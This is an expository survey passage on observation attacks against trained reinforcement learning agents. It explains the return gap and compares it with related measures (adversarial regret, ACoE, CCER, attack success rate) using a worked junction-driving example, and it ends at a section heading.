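# Measuring the cost of observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents by the return gap

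## Policies, returns and attacks on observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Engineers have used it to train game players, robot controllers and driving systems. An observation attack changes the observations a trained agent receives without changing the world itself. For example, an attack might make a camera image show an obstacle on a clear road, causing the agent to brake and lose time unnecessarily. The return gap measures this damage as the reward the agent earns on average without the attack minus the reward the same agent earns on average with it.

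Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, trace attacks on agents' observations to two reports from early 2017, one of them their own. In the other, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took agents already trained to play Atari video games and altered the pixels of each frame before the agent received it. Researchers already knew that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label, and the Atari agents had the same weakness.

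Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized observation attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which became the standard setting. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, credit it as the theoretical foundation of the subject, and papers from late 2026 use it almost unchanged.

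### States, policies and returns

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in some state s at each step. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the rule that maps what the agent observes to a single action or to a probability for each action. In most work on attacks, the policy is a neural network that has finished training, so π stays fixed while the attacker alters its inputs.

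The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. It comes in two kinds. The episode return is the plain sum. The discounted return gives later rewards less weight, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number a little below 1. The expected discounted return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

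where the average runs over every source of chance: the starting state, the policy's own randomness and the world's. For the expected episode return, set γ to 1 and stop the sum when the episode ends.

The measured loss from an attack can depend heavily on whether returns are discounted. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) reports both figures for an agent that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent earned about 5,275 per episode as a plain sum and 421.5 as a discounted return with γ = 0.99. With this γ, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at 37%, and a reward 500 steps away at less than 1%. An attack that lowers rewards late in the episode can therefore greatly reduce the plain sum while barely changing the discounted return. Huang and colleagues reported undiscounted sums in 2017, so losses from different papers are not always directly comparable.

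Three further quantities come up whenever anyone tries to explain where a loss came from. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows π. The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the same thing except that the agent takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

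The occupancy measures how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

The factor (1 − γ) is there only to make the occupancies of all the states add up to one.

### The junction

In a one-step example, a driving agent arrives at a junction that is Clear with probability 0.9 and Blocked with probability 0.1. The reward for going is 10 if the junction is Clear and −20 if it is Blocked. The reward for braking is 4 in either case. The agent's policy is to go when it observes Clear and brake when it observes Blocked. The episode ends after that one decision, so the discounted and undiscounted returns are equal.

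| True state | Probability | Going earns | Braking earns | Earned on a true report | Earned on a swapped report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Blocked | 0.1 | −20 | 4 | 4 | −20 |

With true reports the policy takes the better action in both states, and its clean return is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9 + 0.4 = 9.4.

Now suppose that an adversary always swaps the reports. When the junction is Clear the agent sees Blocked, brakes and earns 4. When it is Blocked the agent sees Clear, goes and earns −20. The attacked return is

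0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 3.6 − 2 = 1.6.

The attack does not make the junction more dangerous or change the policy. The whole loss of 7.8 in return occurs because the policy chooses actions that would be good in the state it observes, but that state is not the true one.

Under this policy, a Clear junction has value 10 and a Blocked one has value 4. Braking at a Clear junction has an advantage of 4 − 10 = −6, and going at a Blocked one has an advantage of −20 − 4 = −24. Because there is only one step, the occupancy of each state equals its probability, 0.9 for Clear and 0.1 for Blocked.

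### The observation adversary

Zhang and colleagues write the adversary as a function ν that maps the true state s to a report ν(s). The policy chooses its action from the report, but the reward and next state still depend on s. Their follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a car's GPS, where an error changes the car's reported position but not its actual one. Shoving a robot changes its state, and altering the friction of the floor changes the dynamics, so both fall under a different branch of robust reinforcement learning.

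Since the agent acts only through the report, an observation attack amounts to replacing one policy with another. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make this explicit by defining

$$\pi_\nu(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \nu(s)).$$

The attacked return J(π_ν) is then the return of the policy π_ν in the unchanged environment, defined as for any other policy. At the junction, π_ν brakes when the way is clear and drives when it is blocked.

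An adversary free to report anything would make the problem trivial, so the model gives each state s a set B(s) of allowed reports. The usual choice is the ε-ball

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The symbol ‖·‖∞ denotes the largest change in any single input. The adversary may therefore shift every pixel or sensor reading at once, each by at most the perturbation budget ε. Other ways of measuring the change suit other attackers. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change across the image, which lets the adversary alter a few pixels drastically. In the table-tennis game Pong, this adversary drew a fake ball below the real one.

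A budget ε is hard to interpret without its units, because an ε of 0.1 could be a tiny change in one paper and a large one in another. In their Atari tests, Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set ε to 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. For simulated robots, they used values such as 0.05 and 0.075 on normalised sensor readings. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies ε to the raw readings instead, so each budget is specific to its environment.

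The ball also only roughly approximates the changes an attacker could make undetected. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with road signs. An agent may be unable to tell that someone has altered the number on a speed-limit sign, so the altered sign belongs among the allowed reports. A speed-limit sign turned into a stop sign does not, because the change might be easy to detect. Distance in pixels matches this distinction only loosely. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, explicitly exclude from their threat model attacks that change the meaning of an image and leave the ε-ball, including those built with image-generating diffusion models.

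Li and colleagues allow an even narrower set of reports, only those that leave the optimal action unchanged. With this restriction, they prove that some policy is optimal both with and without the attack, which does not hold in general for the wider set used by Zhang and colleagues. The junction example does not meet their condition, because it allows both reports in both states, and the optimal action is to go when the state is Clear but to brake when it is Blocked.

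Within these limits, the adversary knows more than the agent, which receives only the reports. The adversary knows the true state and, in the strongest attacks, the agent's network as well. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is a Markov decision process in which the action is the choice of report and the reward is the agent's reward with the sign flipped. A worst adversary for a given policy therefore exists, at least in a finite problem, and an attacker can train a network to approximate it with the same algorithms that trained the agent.

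### Partial observability and belief

The agent's problem is harder because it no longer knows which state it is in. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent facing a fixed adversary is in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the best action generally depends on the history of reports and actions, not just the latest report.

They illustrate this on a small grid with a goal and several traps. The agent's policy came from an exact table, so there was no neural network to attack. An adversary that could shift the reported position by one cell still repeatedly steered the agent into a trap. Against the same adversary, a POMDP solver produced a controller with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward. Part of an agent's weakness can therefore lie in its policy, however good its perception is.

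What such a controller needs to carry from step to step is a belief: a probability distribution over the states the agent may really be in, given what it has observed. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, use the standard Bayesian update. After action a and a new report o, the belief in each candidate state s′ becomes

$$b'(s') \propto P_\nu(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

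The sum updates the old belief using the environment's dynamics. The factor in front reweights each candidate state s′ by the probability that the adversary sends this report when the true state is s′.

In the junction example, suppose an adversary swaps the report one time in five. When the agent sees Blocked, either the junction is Clear and the adversary swapped the report (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or it is Blocked and the adversary left the report alone (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The agent's belief in Clear is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, so the way is probably clear despite the report. Braking is still right, because it earns a certain 4, while going would earn about 0.8 on average. If the adversary always swaps the report and the agent knows this, the agent can reverse every report and recover its return of 9.4.

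The update requires knowledge of ν, which a real agent seldom has. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2020 that a plain POMDP doesn't capture the worst case, because its observations follow fixed probabilities, whereas a worst-case adversary chooses them based on the policy it is attacking. They also proved that, against such an adversary, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

The agent in Venkatesh and colleagues' method keeps only the set of states consistent with its history. At each step, it discards candidates further than ε from the current reported state and moves the rest forward through the dynamics. This requires ε and a model of the world but no assumption about how the adversary behaves, and an exact update never discards the true state. Because the set has no probabilities, the agent has to guard against the worst state in it. On their small test grid, the set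 rarely narrowed to one state.

### The attacks

Experiments tend to reuse the same attacks, which differ mainly in the objective they maximise. Random noise has no objective and shifts each input by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes it as a baseline, to test whether unstructured disturbance is enough to do harm.

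Projected gradient descent (PGD) is strictly a search method. It repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases a chosen measure of harm, and projects it back into the ε-ball whenever it leaves. In papers on Atari agents, "a PGD attack" with no further label usually means an attack intended to move the network away from the action it would rank highest on the true frame.

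The maximal action difference (MAD) attack chooses the false observation that maximises the distance between the policy's response to it and its response to the true state. For policies that assign probabilities to actions, this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The MAD objective does not include whether the changed action lowers the return.

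The critic attack does try to account for the loss in return. It uses a critic, a learned estimate of value, to look for the report that triggers the action with the lowest value in the true state. But many agents come only with an estimate of V, so attackers often choose the report with the lowest V instead. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this is the wrong target, because a low V means the reported state would be bad, not that the resulting action is bad in the true state. At the junction, Blocked has the lower V, so this version always reports Blocked, the agent always brakes, and the return falls only to 4. Choosing reports by the action's value in the true state swaps both reports and lowers the return to 1.6.

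All of these attacks choose each reported observation to worsen the agent's current move, without planning ahead, which is why the literature calls them myopic. PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), the learned attack of Sun and colleagues, maximises the loss in total reward over the whole episode. It can therefore allow a harmless-looking move now if that move leads the agent towards states where it loses more reward later.

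Strategically timed attacks have a second kind of budget, a cap on the number of steps at which the adversary may interfere. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the agent's reward as much as possible by altering few frames, partly because an adversary that interferes at every step is easier to detect. Their adversary attacks only when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. In Pong, an altered frame has no effect while the ball is far from the paddle, but at the right moment it makes the agent move down instead of up and miss. Across five Atari games, the timed attacks reduced reward as much as attacking every frame did, while altering about a quarter as many frames.

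## The return gap and the comparisons it is confused with

For a policy π and an observation adversary ν, the return gap is the clean return minus the attacked return:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu).$$

At the junction with swapped reports, the return gap is 9.4 − 1.6 = 7.8. Both returns are measured with the same policy, environment and true starting states, and only the reports differ.

The worst-case gap is the largest return gap that any adversary within the perturbation budget can cause. Chen and colleagues write it as

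$$\sup_{\nu}\,\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)\right]$$

and call it performance degradation. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the name "performance gap" for the same difference. The clean return does not depend on ν, so the adversary that causes the largest gap is also the one that leaves the agent with the lowest return.

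The gap can be negative when the policy is not optimal in the clean environment, because a mistake can happen to raise its return. An adversary cannot improve on an optimal policy, because π_ν is also a policy in that environment. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire and colleagues report that the score of an agent called WocaR-PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rose from 3,136 to 3,242 under random perturbations, a gap of −106. Elsewhere they give the same clean score with a spread of 463, so the gain is probably noise.

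### Adversarial regret

The comparison is older than its current names. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018) uses it to define an attack as a change to the observations that lowers the return below what the learned policy would otherwise earn.

A year later, Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, turned the difference into a measurement called "adversarial regret". Adversarial regret at time T is the unperturbed agent's return minus the perturbed agent's return, both counted up to T, which can be the end of the episode or any earlier point of interest. They defined an agent's test-time robustness as the maximum adversarial regret that an adversary can cause with a limited number of perturbations, so a larger "robustness" value means a less robust agent.

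One experiment used CartPole, a simple task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. The adversary could force the agent's worst action whenever it interfered, and it was trained to decide when to do so. Against agents trained with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO2 and A2C), an adversary with no cap on perturbations caused average regrets of 488 to 491, using between seven and nine perturbations per episode. The agents were about equally fragile without a cap, but with a cap of five perturbations, the regret was about 462 for DQN, 268 for PPO2 and 224 for A2C. A return gap therefore means little unless the perturbation cap is reported with it.

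### From regret to Adversarial Counterfactual Error

The "regret" in *Regret-based Defense* is also a clean value minus an attacked value for one policy, but Belaire and colleagues measure it from the state that the agent observes, z:

$$\delta^{\pi,\nu}(z) = V^\pi(z) - V^{\pi,\nu}(z).$$

The first term is what the policy would earn from z with no adversary. The second is what it earns when it observes z but is in some other state s. Inverting the adversary gives this state, s = ν⁻¹(z). This works when the adversary swaps the reports, since each report then comes from exactly one state, but not when it always reports Blocked, since that report could come from either state.

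In their later paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, Belaire and colleagues replaced the inverted state with a belief. They named the result Adversarial Counterfactual Error (ACoE):

$$\text{ACoE} = V(s_o) - U(b).$$

Here s_o is the observed state, V(s_o) is the clean value of that state, b is the belief about the true state, and U(b) is the value of continuing from that belief with the adversary present. When the adversary always reports Blocked, the agent's belief in Clear stays at 0.9. The agent brakes and earns 4, so U(b) = 4 even though the agent cannot tell which state produced the report.

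The subtraction makes sense only if both values belong to the same policy. The best policy needs only the current state when there is no adversary, but it may need the whole history against a fixed one. A policy that uses only the latest observation would therefore be at a disadvantage in the attacked world.

Belaire and colleagues write the policy as π(I), where I is the history of observed states and actions so far, so that the same function can run in both the clean and the attacked world. In the clean world the policy needs only the latest observation, but under attack it can use the rest of I to form a belief about the true state. The clean world is then a special case in which the adversary reports every state truthfully.

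The general form matters mostly for the definition. A network that reads the full history takes a lot of compute to train, so the main experiments use only policies that read the current observation, and a version with memory appears in an appendix. With that restriction, the attacked policy is again π(a | ν(s)).

### Had the adversary been absent, or had the report been true

The return gap and ACoE both compare an attacked agent with an unattacked one, but they start the unattacked agent in different states. A true-state gap starts it in the state the attacked agent is really in, while an observed-state gap starts it in the state the adversary reported. The return gap, J(π) − J(π_ν), is the true-state gap averaged over starting states. ACoE is an observed-state gap, the form both Belaire papers use.

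The return gap can differ a great deal from the true-state gap. When the reports at the junction are swapped and the way is really Blocked, the agent earns −20 instead of 4, a true-state gap of 24. When the way is really Clear, it earns 4 instead of 10, a gap of 6. The return gap is the average of these gaps, weighted by the probabilities of Clear (0.9) and Blocked (0.1), which is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 24 = 7.8.

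When the agent sees Clear, it would earn 10 if the observation were true but actually earns −20, so the observed-state gap is 30. When it sees Blocked, it brakes and earns 4, which is also what it would earn if the junction were blocked, so the gap is 0. The junction is actually clear, so by braking the agent earns 6 less than it would by driving on, but the observed-state gap does not count this loss. The agent sees Clear one time in ten, so the average gap is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0 = 3.0.

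Other adversaries at the same junction produce stranger results:

| Adversary | Attacked return | Average true-state gap | Average observed-state gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swaps the report | 1.6 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Always reports Blocked | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Always reports Clear | 7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Swaps one report in five at random | 7.84 | 1.56 | 0.6 |

By the observed-state gap, always reporting Clear is as harmful as always swapping, although it costs the agent less than a third as much. Always reporting Blocked looks harmless, although it costs more than half of the clean return. Both columns subtract the same attacked return, so the whole disagreement lies in the clean value they start from:

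$$\text{true-state gap} - \text{observed-state gap} = \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_0)] - \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(\nu(s_0))].$$

With swapped reports, the average clean value is 9.4 for the real states and only 4.6 for the reported ones. The difference of 4.8 is exactly 7.8 − 3.0. An adversary that makes the world look worse than it is lowers the baseline, so the measured damage is too small, and one that makes the world look better has the opposite effect.

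The two gaps, measured from the start of an episode, are therefore equal whenever the first observation is true and the agent knows that it is. The junction example has only one decision, so a true first report would leave nothing to attack. Suppose instead that the episode begins one step earlier, when the car drives up to the junction with a true report of its position and earns no reward yet. Measured from there without discounting, both gaps are 7.8 for the adversary that swaps the later report, though they still differ when measured at the junction itself.

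Belaire and colleagues chose observed states because those are all the agent has when it makes a decision. That is a good reason to train on the observed-state form, which their cumulative gaps (CCER in the first paper and C-ACoE in the second) build on. It is a much weaker reason to use that form to report how much an attack reduced the return, because someone testing an agent in a simulator knows the true state and can run the agent again without the adversary.

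### Regret against the best policy, and worst-case value

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "regret" usually means the shortfall against the best policy available. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses it for the extra cost a policy incurs relative to the optimal one. It also measures an optimality gap, which is the policy's expected discounted cost minus the lowest possible cost, scaled by the size of that lowest cost. Such a measure requires the task's optimal value, which is known for few realistic tasks, whereas the return gap requires only running the agent with and without the adversary.

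The price of that convenience is that the return gap contains no information about whether the agent was any good to begin with. Compare three policies at the junction, with swapped reports as the attack:

| Policy | Clean return | Attacked return | Return gap | Clean regret against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the report | 9.4 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Always go | 7 | 7 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Always brake | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5.4 |

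The best policy without an attack has the largest gap. The other two never look at the report, so no observation attack can touch them. Adding the last two columns gives the total shortfall under attack, since for an optimal policy π*,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\nu) = [J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] + [J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)].$$

An agent can therefore shrink its gap by getting worse at the task. This is why Belaire and colleagues minimise their cumulative gap and maximise the clean value at the same time.

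Worst-case value is the return a policy earns under the most damaging allowed adversary. It equals the clean return minus the worst-case gap. For the three policies in the table, it is also the attacked return, because swapping both reports is the worst an adversary can do at this junction. Always going and always braking have the same gap, but their worst-case values are 7 and 4 respectively.

A requirement on worst-case value can admit different policies from a requirement on the return gap. Andam and colleagues train agents to maximise clean return subject to a floor on worst-case value, J(π^wc) ≥ d, where π^wc is the policy under an optimal adversary. At the junction, only the policy that always goes would meet a floor of 5, whereas both of the policies that ignore the report would meet a limit of 1 on the worst-case gap.

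Ranking trained agents by return gap can also give the opposite order from ranking them by return under attack. In the ACoE paper, an agent called A3B earned 5,538 on HalfCheetah without an attack and 4,986 under the maximal action difference attack. An older agent called RAD earned 4,426 and 4,240. A3B's gap is about three times as large (552 against 186), but it earned about 750 more under attack, so it would be the better choice for deployment where that attack is present.

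Like "regret", the word "gap" does not reliably show which comparison is being made. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents with learned models of their environment, reports an "adaptive robustness gap". This is how much better a defence performs against an attacker that ignores it than against one that takes it into account. Both measurements are taken under attack, so neither is a clean return.

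### How often an attack changes the action

Another common statistic is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that change the agent's action. It is easy to compute and easy to mistake for a measure of harm. At the junction, always reporting Blocked changes the action in 90% of episodes and lowers the average return by 5.4, while always reporting Clear changes it in 10% of episodes and lowers the average return by 2.4. Each changed action therefore reduces the return by 6 in the first case and 24 in the second, because a needless stop does much less harm than driving into an obstruction.

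Belaire and colleagues found an extreme version of this in a simulated motorway task. They ran the strategically timed attack, which interferes only at selected moments, against five robustly trained agents that each scored about 22 without an attack. The last column shows 22 minus each agent's score under attack.

| Agent | Attempted attacks | Attempts that changed the action | Attacked score | Approximate return gap |
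|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 4.16 | 17.8 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 6.63 | 15.4 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 18 | 4.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 20.1 | 1.9 |

RADIAL was the hardest agent to fool, yet its score fell the most. Its training discourages it from changing its action when the input changes slightly, but does nothing to limit how much the remaining mistakes reduce its score. RAD-CHT changed its action in 60% of attempts but kept nearly all of its score. RAD-PPO and WocaR were fooled at similar rates, but WocaR's score fell almost four times as much.

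The shared baseline of 22 is rough. RADIAL's clean score on this task is 28.55 in the same paper's main results, which would make its gap larger still. The counts are also hard to reconcile with the scores, because six attempts at a 5% success rate come to only 0.3 changed actions. If that is an average per episode, most of RADIAL's episodes contained no changed action at all, and the fall in average score from 22 to 4 is hard to explain. The table is still good evidence that success rate and lost return do not always rise together, but it is not a reliable guide to how much one changed action reduces the return.

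Later work found a milder mismatch in a different kind of agent, one that plans with a learned world model. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched automatically for strong attacks on these agents and recorded the drop in reward separately from the share of actions that changed. On Atari games, the full search found attacks that changed 56.8% of actions and caused a normalised reward drop of 0.665. Without its two main components, the search found attacks that changed more actions (60.2%) but caused a smaller reward drop (0.615).

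In Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole test, the adversary succeeds every time it interferes, so the success rate is the same for both agents. The difference in regret, 462 for DQN and 224 for A2C, comes from when the adversary interferes and how well each policy recovers from a bad action, not from how easily each network is fooled.

### Lost information

The return gap can be large even when the adversary hides no information from the agent. Swapping reports produces the largest gap of any attack at the junction, 7.8, but an agent that knows about the swapping can reverse every report and lose nothing. The gap therefore does not measure the value of what the adversary hid.

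The adversary that always reports Blocked gives the agent no information, so the best the agent can do is choose one action for every junction. Going earns 7 on average and braking earns 4, so even an agent that knows the adversary's strategy loses at least 9.4 − 7 = 2.4. The policy that trusts reports brakes at every junction and loses 5.4. The other 3.0 comes from responding badly to a report it should have ignored. This attack has a smaller return gap than swapping, although it destroys far more information.

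Random swapping is different again. If the adversary swaps one report in five, braking is still the right response to a Blocked report, and going on a Clear report earns about 9.2 on average. Trusting the report is therefore the best policy even for an agent that knows the swap rate, and the whole gap of 1.56 is unavoidable. In general, writing J_ν(σ) for the return of a policy σ that can use the history and knows ν,

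$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu) = \left[J(\pi) - \max_\sigma J_\nu(\sigma)\right] + \left[\max_\sigma J_\nu(\sigma) - J(\pi_\nu)\right].$$

When π is optimal without an attack, the first bracket is the loss that no agent could avoid, and the second is the loss that a defender could recover with a better response.

This split depends on the agent knowing the adversary, and it may be impossible to identify the adversary from the reports alone. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its position through a camera. If the camera is mirrored and the chance of starting on the left drops to 0.3, the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. Its observations look normal until it moves and the image moves in the opposite direction.

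An observation adversary cannot change where the agent starts, but it can hide in a similar way. At the junction, it could report Clear whenever the way is Blocked, and Blocked one time in nine when the way is Clear. The agent would still see Clear 90% of the time, as it would without the attack, but its return would fall from 9.4 to 6.4.

### Whether it is still the same policy

The return gap isolates the effect of the attack only if the same policy produced both returns. This is easy to arrange for an agent without memory whose network has finished training. But many modern agents have memory, so their next action depends on an internal state built from everything they have seen.

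Guo and colleagues attacked agents that keep an internal state, with all the weights fixed. The agent builds this state from its observations and past actions, so altering the observations changes the state both directly and through the actions they lead to. Two copies of the agent, one clean and one attacked, could therefore receive the same observation at the same moment and act differently. They still follow the same policy if "policy" means the map from the whole history to an action, as in the definition of ACoE. Wibowo and colleagues take the same view and count observation histories, beliefs and recurrent memory as internal to the policy.

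When an agent has memory, the return gap can include harm that continues after the adversary has stopped, because a false observation stays in the agent's internal state. Memory can also help the agent recover. For example, an agent that passes 100 junctions in a row might trust the first ten reports and, if six or more of them are Blocked, reverse every report from then on. With true reports, it almost never switches and earns about 940 in total. With swapped reports, it almost always switches after the tenth junction and earns about 861, so its return gap is about 79. An agent that trusts reports throughout has a gap of 780. Over the first ten junctions alone, both agents have a gap of 78. The gap for an agent that learns during the run therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the run's length.

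Adaptation between episodes makes it even harder to assume that both scores come from the same policy. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) introduces Protected, a defence that trains a finite set of policies in advance and adjusts how it weights them during testing. According to Belaire and colleagues, it updates these weights after each episode, using that episode's return, for up to 800 episodes. If one copy adapts without an adversary and another adapts under attack, they may end up with different weights. Subtracting one final score from the other then compares two policies, each adapted to its own conditions.

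One way to restore a fair comparison is to freeze the mix at some point and run the frozen version with and without the adversary. The other is to treat the adaptation procedure as a single policy with a very long memory and count the returns from all 800 episodes, including the early ones in which it was still losing. The second suits game playing, where a few hundred losses are acceptable. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car cannot adapt after a crash, and they also test a version of Protected with no adaptation. On HalfCheetah, adaptation raised the clean score by about 2,300 but the score under the maximal action difference attack by only about 240, so the difference between clean and attacked scores grew tenfold although the agent did better in both conditions.

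The difference between two returns is not a return gap when the agents were trained differently. Wibowo and colleagues point to such a case in published results for HalfCheetah. An agent trained without noise scored 5,751, but only 901 when tested with random noise added to its observations. That difference of 4,850 is a return gap, with random noise in place of an adversary. In the same results, one of the agents trained on noisy rewards and tested without noise scored 6,812. This score belongs to a separately trained policy, so subtracting it from 5,751 gives a misleading −1,061, as if noisy rewards had helped the agent. Wibowo and colleagues note that the comparison does not measure how a fixed policy responds to noise.

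The same mistake is easy to make with defences. In the ACoE paper, an ordinary agent scored 5,794 on HalfCheetah without an attack, and the robustly trained A3B scored 4,986 under attack. The difference is 808, but A3B's return gap is only 552, because A3B scored 5,538 without an attack. The other 256 is the difference between the two agents' clean scores.

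## Breaking the gap down over a trajectory

The return gap is one number for a whole episode, but many reinforcement learning algorithms learn one step at a time. A value-based method such as DQN estimates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. This works because the best way to continue from a state is the same however the agent got there, a property known as optimal substructure. To train an agent to reduce its return gap with such a method, one needs a per-step loss that sums to the gap over the episode and preserves optimal substructure.

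In *Regret-based Defense*, Belaire and colleagues give three reasons for not minimising the worst-case gap directly. The maximum is over all possible adversaries, of which there may be infinitely many. Computing the gradient of the gap requires simulating a combinatorial number of attacked trajectories. The problem also lacks optimal substructure, so there is no theoretical basis for solving it with methods like DQN.

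A small example shows how optimal substructure fails. A car that receives a true report at a turning takes the main road and earns 10, whatever it observes there. A false report can send it down a side road instead. On the side road it can drive slowly, ignore all reports and earn 5, or drive normally and earn 10 with true reports and 9 under attack. Measured from the start of the side road, the gap is 0 for slow driving and 1 for normal driving. Over the whole trip, the unattacked car earns 10 on the main road, so the worst-case gap is 10 − 5 = 5 with slow driving and 10 − 9 = 1 with normal driving. Because the attacked and unattacked cars are on different roads, a policy that minimises the gap from one road can increase the gap for the whole trip.

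### CCER, summed along the clean trajectory

Belaire and colleagues therefore replace the gap with Cumulative Contradictory Expected Regret (CCER). With z_t for the reported state at step t and a_t = π(z_t) for the action, it equals

$$\delta_{\text{CCER}}(z_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \max_{s \in N(z_t)}\left\{R(z_t,a_t) - R(s,a_t)\right\}\right].$$

N(z_t) is the set of states within ε of the reported state z_t, any of which could be the true one. Each step adds the reward the action would earn if z_t were the true state, minus the lowest reward the same action could earn in any state in N(z_t). This difference is never negative, because N(z_t) includes z_t. Each state follows from the previous one under the ordinary dynamics, so the sum runs along the clean trajectory and adds, at every step, the loss from an attack that could have happened there.

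This definition restores optimal substructure almost by construction, because the current step's contribution to the gap depends only on the current action, and later choices cannot affect which state comes next. Reducing the later contributions therefore always reduces the total.

The junction example shows how far CCER can be from the return gap. CCER assigns 30 when the agent sees Clear and 0 when it sees Blocked, the same as the observed-state gaps under swapped reports. On the clean trajectory the agent sees Clear nine times in ten, so CCER is 0.9 × 30 = 27, while the worst-case return gap is 7.8. CCER counts every clear junction as if it could be a blocked one, although only one in ten is blocked, and it leaves out the loss from needless braking. The policy that always goes also has a CCER of 27, although it ignores all reports and its return gap is 0.

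CCER has an ancestor in planning problems where the rewards and dynamics are uncertain. In 2013 Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, looked for policies whose regret against the best policy stays small under every plausible model. (Varakantham is also an author of both Belaire papers.) Minimising regret exactly was expensive, so they introduced Cumulative Expected Regret (CER), which adds up

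$$R^*(s) - R(s,a), \qquad R^*(s) = \max_{a'} R(s,a')$$

along the policy's trajectory. CER compares different actions in the same state, whereas CCER compares different states under the same action. Both compare only immediate rewards, and both have optimal substructure for that reason. For CER this requires the uncertainties at different steps to be independent.

Ahmed and colleagues showed that regret and CER over H steps differ by at most

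$$\left[\max_s R^*(s) - \min_s R^*(s)\right] \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

They are equal if the best immediate reward is the same in every state. But if a task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, the bound without discounting allows a difference of up to H, although the regret cannot exceed 1.

In experiments on a 4 × 4 grid with random obstacles and rewards, the policies that minimised CER stayed within this bound. But Ahmed and colleagues found no correlation between the simulated regret of these policies and that of policies that minimised regret itself, and could not explain why. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) tested a version of CER defined in terms of costs and found that policies optimising it often did poorly on worst-case regret. They called the measure myopic because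 it compares actions locally and does not evaluate overall performance.

Rigter and colleagues also warned about choosing the worst case separately at every step. If the uncertain parts of a model depend on one another, an adversary can then combine pieces of models that could never occur together, which makes the computed regret too high. CCER has a similar weakness because it picks the worst neighbour at each step separately, and the states it picks need not form a trajectory that any agent could follow.

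### C-ACoE, summed along the attacked trajectory

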